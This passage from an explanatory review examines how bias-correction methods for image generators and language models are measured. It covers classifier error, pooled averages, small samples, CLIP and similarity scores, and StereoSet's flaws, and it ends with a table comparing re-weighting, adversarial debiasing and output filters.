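CLIP missed much of the original skew towards White people, so it made the correction look weaker than it was. Gaintseva and colleagues call their CLIP results conservative, which is fair here. A classifier with the opposite error would have made the method look better than it was. Even the two people agreed on race only about 80% of the time, so no classifier can determine it conclusively. Most of these classifiers also sort everyone into two genders by appearance, which leaves non-binary people out of the results.

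### Averages and small samples

Even with a perfect classifier, opposite skews in different professions can cancel out when the pictures are pooled. When Gaintseva and colleagues tested FairImagen on SDXL, the pooled distance from an even split was 9.8 points, but the average distance by profession was 37.2. On the same test, their own method had a pooled distance of 0.8 points and an average distance by profession of 17.3.

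Scoring each profession creates another difficulty, because small samples are rarely balanced. Chen and colleagues generated six pictures per prompt. A generator that chose each person's gender with a fair coin would score 0.69 for fairness on average, because fewer than a third of its six-picture sets would show three men and three women. A generator that strictly alternated between men and women would score 1, even though users would see the same balance from both in the long run.

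### Scores that reward doing nothing

Some quality scores favour uncorrected models. One score in *LightFair* measures how similar corrected pictures are to the originals. Any method that changes some of the men into women will score lower, and *LightFair* accepts this drop as expected. In the gender test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Unified Concept Editing had the highest similarity (87.9) but raised gender bias from 0.85 to 0.90. LightFair scored 75.3 and cut the bias to 0.33.

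CLIP scores have a subtler version of the problem. Most of these papers use them to check that a method still follows the prompt, but *LightFair* shows that CLIP places "CEO" closer to pictures of men and "nurse" closer to pictures of women. A picture of a female CEO may therefore score lower than an equally good one of a male CEO, and a small drop after debiasing might reflect CLIP's bias rather than worse pictures. The collapse in Fair Diffusion's scores on Stable Diffusion 3 is too large to dismiss as CLIP's bias, particularly since scores from a separate image-quality model also collapsed.

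Other tests measure image quality on the wrong pictures. Gaintseva and colleagues used 30,000 general prompts and found almost no change. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but many of those prompts don't involve a person whose gender the method would change, so the test can't show whether the corrected portraits got worse.

### What a stereotype score can miss

Text benchmarks have similar weaknesses. On StereoSet, a model that always favours the stereotype for one group and the opposite for another can get the ideal stereotype score of 50%. The score also ignores the size of the preference, so a model that slightly favours every stereotype scores the same as one that strongly favours them all.

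The sentence pairs are often poor opposites. In the example about a Hispanic neighbour, not speaking English isn't the opposite of going to college, and a model could prefer either sentence because of its wording or because it is more common. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined StereoSet and three similar benchmarks and found that it is often unclear what they measure. A small change in a StereoSet score is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked, or that it has caused harm elsewhere.

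### The three families compared

None of these studies tested re-weighting, adversarial debiasing and output filters all on the same generator. The best results below come from different systems and measures, so we can't use them to rank the three approaches.

| | Re-weighting and re-sampling | Adversarial debiasing | Output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training data, group labels or a reference set, and a training run | The model's internals, group labels and a training run | Finished outputs; correcting skew also takes group labels, a target and the model's usual shares |
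| What researchers measured | Group shares in generated faces; associations in image encoders; leakage in classifiers | Mostly leakage and error rates in classifiers; replies from a small chatbot | Mostly toxic text and wrongly blocked text |
| Best result | Face generator: distance from equal shares fell from 22.8 to 8.8 points (Kim and colleagues) | Classifier: leakage fell from 13.4 to 3.3 (Hirota and colleagues). Chatbot: gap in offensive replies fell from 4.8 to 0.5 points (Liu and colleagues) | Language model: toxic prompts that led to at least one high-scoring text in 25 fell from 87% to 31% (Welbl and colleagues) |
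| Known side effect | Copying of repeated images; shifts in other attributes | Lower accuracy; lost content; sometimes more bias on another attribute | Harmless outputs about some groups blocked more often; skew mostly unchanged |
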